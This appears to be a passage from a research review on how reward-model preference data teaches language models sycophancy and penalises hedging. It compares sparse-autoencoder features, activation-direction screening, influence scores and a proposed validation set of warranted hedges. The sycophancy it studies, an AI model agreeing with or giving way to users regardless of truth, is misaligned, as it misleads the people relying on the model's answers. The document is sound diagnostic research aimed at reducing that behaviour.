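The sparse autoencoder method of Movva and colleagues starts from the data, whereas influence functions start from a known bias. It lists the ways in which the two answers in a pair tend to differ. To check that each description fit its feature, they had GPT-5-mini apply the description to 300 pairs not used to write it, and discarded the description if the labels didn't match the network's values. They also compared the features with Community Alignment annotators' written explanations of their choices. At least one of a pair's four active features matched the explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive features.

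Several features concern uncertainty. The last column gives the change in an answer's win rate when it has more of the feature than the other answer, with length held constant.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing, with disclaimers and hypotheticals | −21 points |
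| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 points |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 points |
| Reddit | Gives a definite answer | +8 points |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on individual preferences and circumstances | +1 point |

The change compares the win rate of answers that have the feature with that of answers whose opponent has it, so −21 points means cautious answers in Chatbot Arena win about 39% or 40% of the time. Many of these answers may be partial refusals, so the figure doesn't measure a penalty on hedges alone.

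In PRISM, people talked to models about contested values, and they marked down both answers that took sides and answers that expressed uncertainty instead of answering. Someone who asks about abortion may want a balanced account of the arguments, which has more to do with neutrality than confidence. These preferences don't transfer easily to factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. Since Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, the table gives no evidence about calibrated hedging where accuracy can be checked.

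None of the features published for the seven datasets describes endorsing a user's claim. The closest are an unequivocal "yes" in PRISM (a change of +3 points) and affirmation or well-wishing in HH-RLHF (no change). Movva and colleagues do treat one feature, a critical stance that emphasises harms, as the opposite of sycophancy. Reddit users favoured this stance, but Community Alignment annotators disfavoured it.

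Despite this absence, annotators may still favour agreement. Graders who looked for validation in HH-RLHF found that annotators clearly preferred it. The features come from the answers alone, and an answer's text doesn't show what it is agreeing with. In HH-RLHF, the features achieved only 30% of a reward model's improvement over guessing, compared with 93% in Chatbot Arena. In a separate test with full embeddings, adding prompt-answer interaction terms raised the AUC on HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, while the average gain across datasets was under 0.01. Annotators' choices in HH-RLHF therefore seem to depend on the prompt more than usual. Agreement with the user could be part of the reason, but so could relevance and correctness.

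A developer can also trace a feature to individual pairs by sorting them by their value for that feature. This worked well for refusals, where Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the pairs with the largest values. Reversing labels in the same way for the uncertainty feature in HH-RLHF would reward non-answers along with honest doubt. Someone would first have to read the pairs, or have a judge read them, to separate the two.

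### Screening by a sycophancy direction

Another approach is to find a direction associated with sycophancy in a chat model's activations, run the training examples through the model and measure how far each example's activations point that way. Yang and colleagues used this projection to compare the example answers used for supervised fine-tuning with the preference data used afterwards. They set the zero point at the average example in a model's training data, so scores are comparable only within one model.

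Both kinds of data had positive average scores, and preference data was not consistently more sycophantic than the example answers. The preference data scored higher only in OLMo 3, at +0.066. This fits the finding that preference training adds little sycophancy in most models. But a dataset average could hide a few strongly sycophantic pairs, or many pairs in which the difference between the two answers matters more than the content of either.

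Blank and colleagues used activations to search OLMo 3's preference data pair by pair, with a method that Xiao and Aranguri had proposed in 2026. It has three steps:

1. Compare the model before and after preference training on a set of test questions, and average the difference in activations between their answers. This gives a direction for the change in behaviour.
2. For each training pair, subtract the average activations of the rejected answer from those of the preferred answer.
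3. Remove the pairs whose difference points most nearly in the direction of the change.

This ranking needs no Hessian, unlike an influence score. Blank and colleagues tried different layers and settled on layer 20, which had also worked best in the original study. Removing even 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy. They conclude that its source was spread thinly over the data rather than concentrated in a few bad pairs.

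A failed search can't establish this on its own, since the method may have ranked the pairs badly. The conclusion is more convincing because Blank and colleagues also grouped the pairs by who wrote the answers, and traced much of the increase to those that set a large model's answers against a tiny model's. These pairs make up nearly half of the data. Each one might push only slightly towards giving way under pressure, which would explain why ranking pairs one at a time missed them, but tens of thousands of them push in the same direction.

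Influence scores might help with this kind of problem if researchers added them up by group. The scores are approximately additive when the changes are small, so a source whose pairs each score slightly above zero could still have a large total. Min and colleagues ranked only individual pairs, and their planted labels were a small minority scattered at random among the sources, so their experiment doesn't test this.

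### Tracing the penalty on hedges

Researchers have the methods for a similar search on hedging but haven't yet combined them. Zhou and colleagues counted hedges in a reward model's preference data and then measured the model's scores, but they didn't test which pairs had produced the penalty for hedging. Movva and colleagues can list the pairs in which an annotator rejected an uncertain answer, but they don't know how much each pair affected a reward model or whether the annotator was wrong. Min and colleagues can measure the effect of each pair, but they have applied their method only to length and sycophancy.

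A validation set of warranted hedges is still missing, and it must also include pairs in which the direct answer is better. If the hedged answer were preferred in every validation pair, the training pairs with the most harmful scores would be those in which annotators chose a direct answer over a hedged one, including all those in which the direct answer was right. Reversing those labels would produce a reward model that favours hedging everything.

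A better set would follow the ordering of Fein and colleagues, which ranks a direct right answer first and a direct wrong answer last. It could start with questions that have an answer key. The researchers would sample the assistant many times on each question, count how often it is right, and write pairs based on the result.

| How often the assistant is right | Answer in the pair | Trusted label prefers |
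|---|---|---|
| Nearly always | Right, with and without a hedge | The version without a hedge |
| Seldom | Wrong, with and without a hedge | The version with a hedge |
| Seldom | Right with a hedge, wrong without one | The right answer with a hedge |

The two versions of an answer should be equally long, or the search will also find length bias. A neutral opening could replace the hedge to keep the lengths equal. The hedges should vary in wording so that the gradients don't depend on one phrase. Some of the questions should resemble the training data, because the AUC fell so much when the validation set came from HelpSteer2. This is hard with HH-RLHF, where many of the prompts ask for advice and have no answer key.

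A balanced set can work only if the reward model itself distinguishes the two situations. In another one-parameter model, the parameter is the extra reward for any hedged answer, and hedged answers win 47% of the time in the training data. If the hedge is preferred in every validation pair, a training pair labelled against a hedge has an influence of about +1.0. If the direct answer is preferred in half of the validation pairs, the influence falls to about +0.06, because the two halves pull the only parameter in opposite directions. No choice of validation pairs could identify the unwarranted penalties in such a model.

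The activations of real reward models carry some information about when a hedge is appropriate. After Fein and colleagues removed the hedging direction, their models were left with a preference that depended on whether they could answer the question. Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement looks harder, since the same team's classifiers could barely do it for some models.

Before using the scores to change labels, researchers could repeat the planting experiment. They would take pairs in which annotators preferred a correct, suitably hedged answer to a confident wrong one, reverse some of the labels, and count how many of the reversed pairs rank near the top of the list. A second group of pairs, in which annotators rightly preferred a direct answer to a needlessly hedged one, would show whether the method wrongly flags correct labels.
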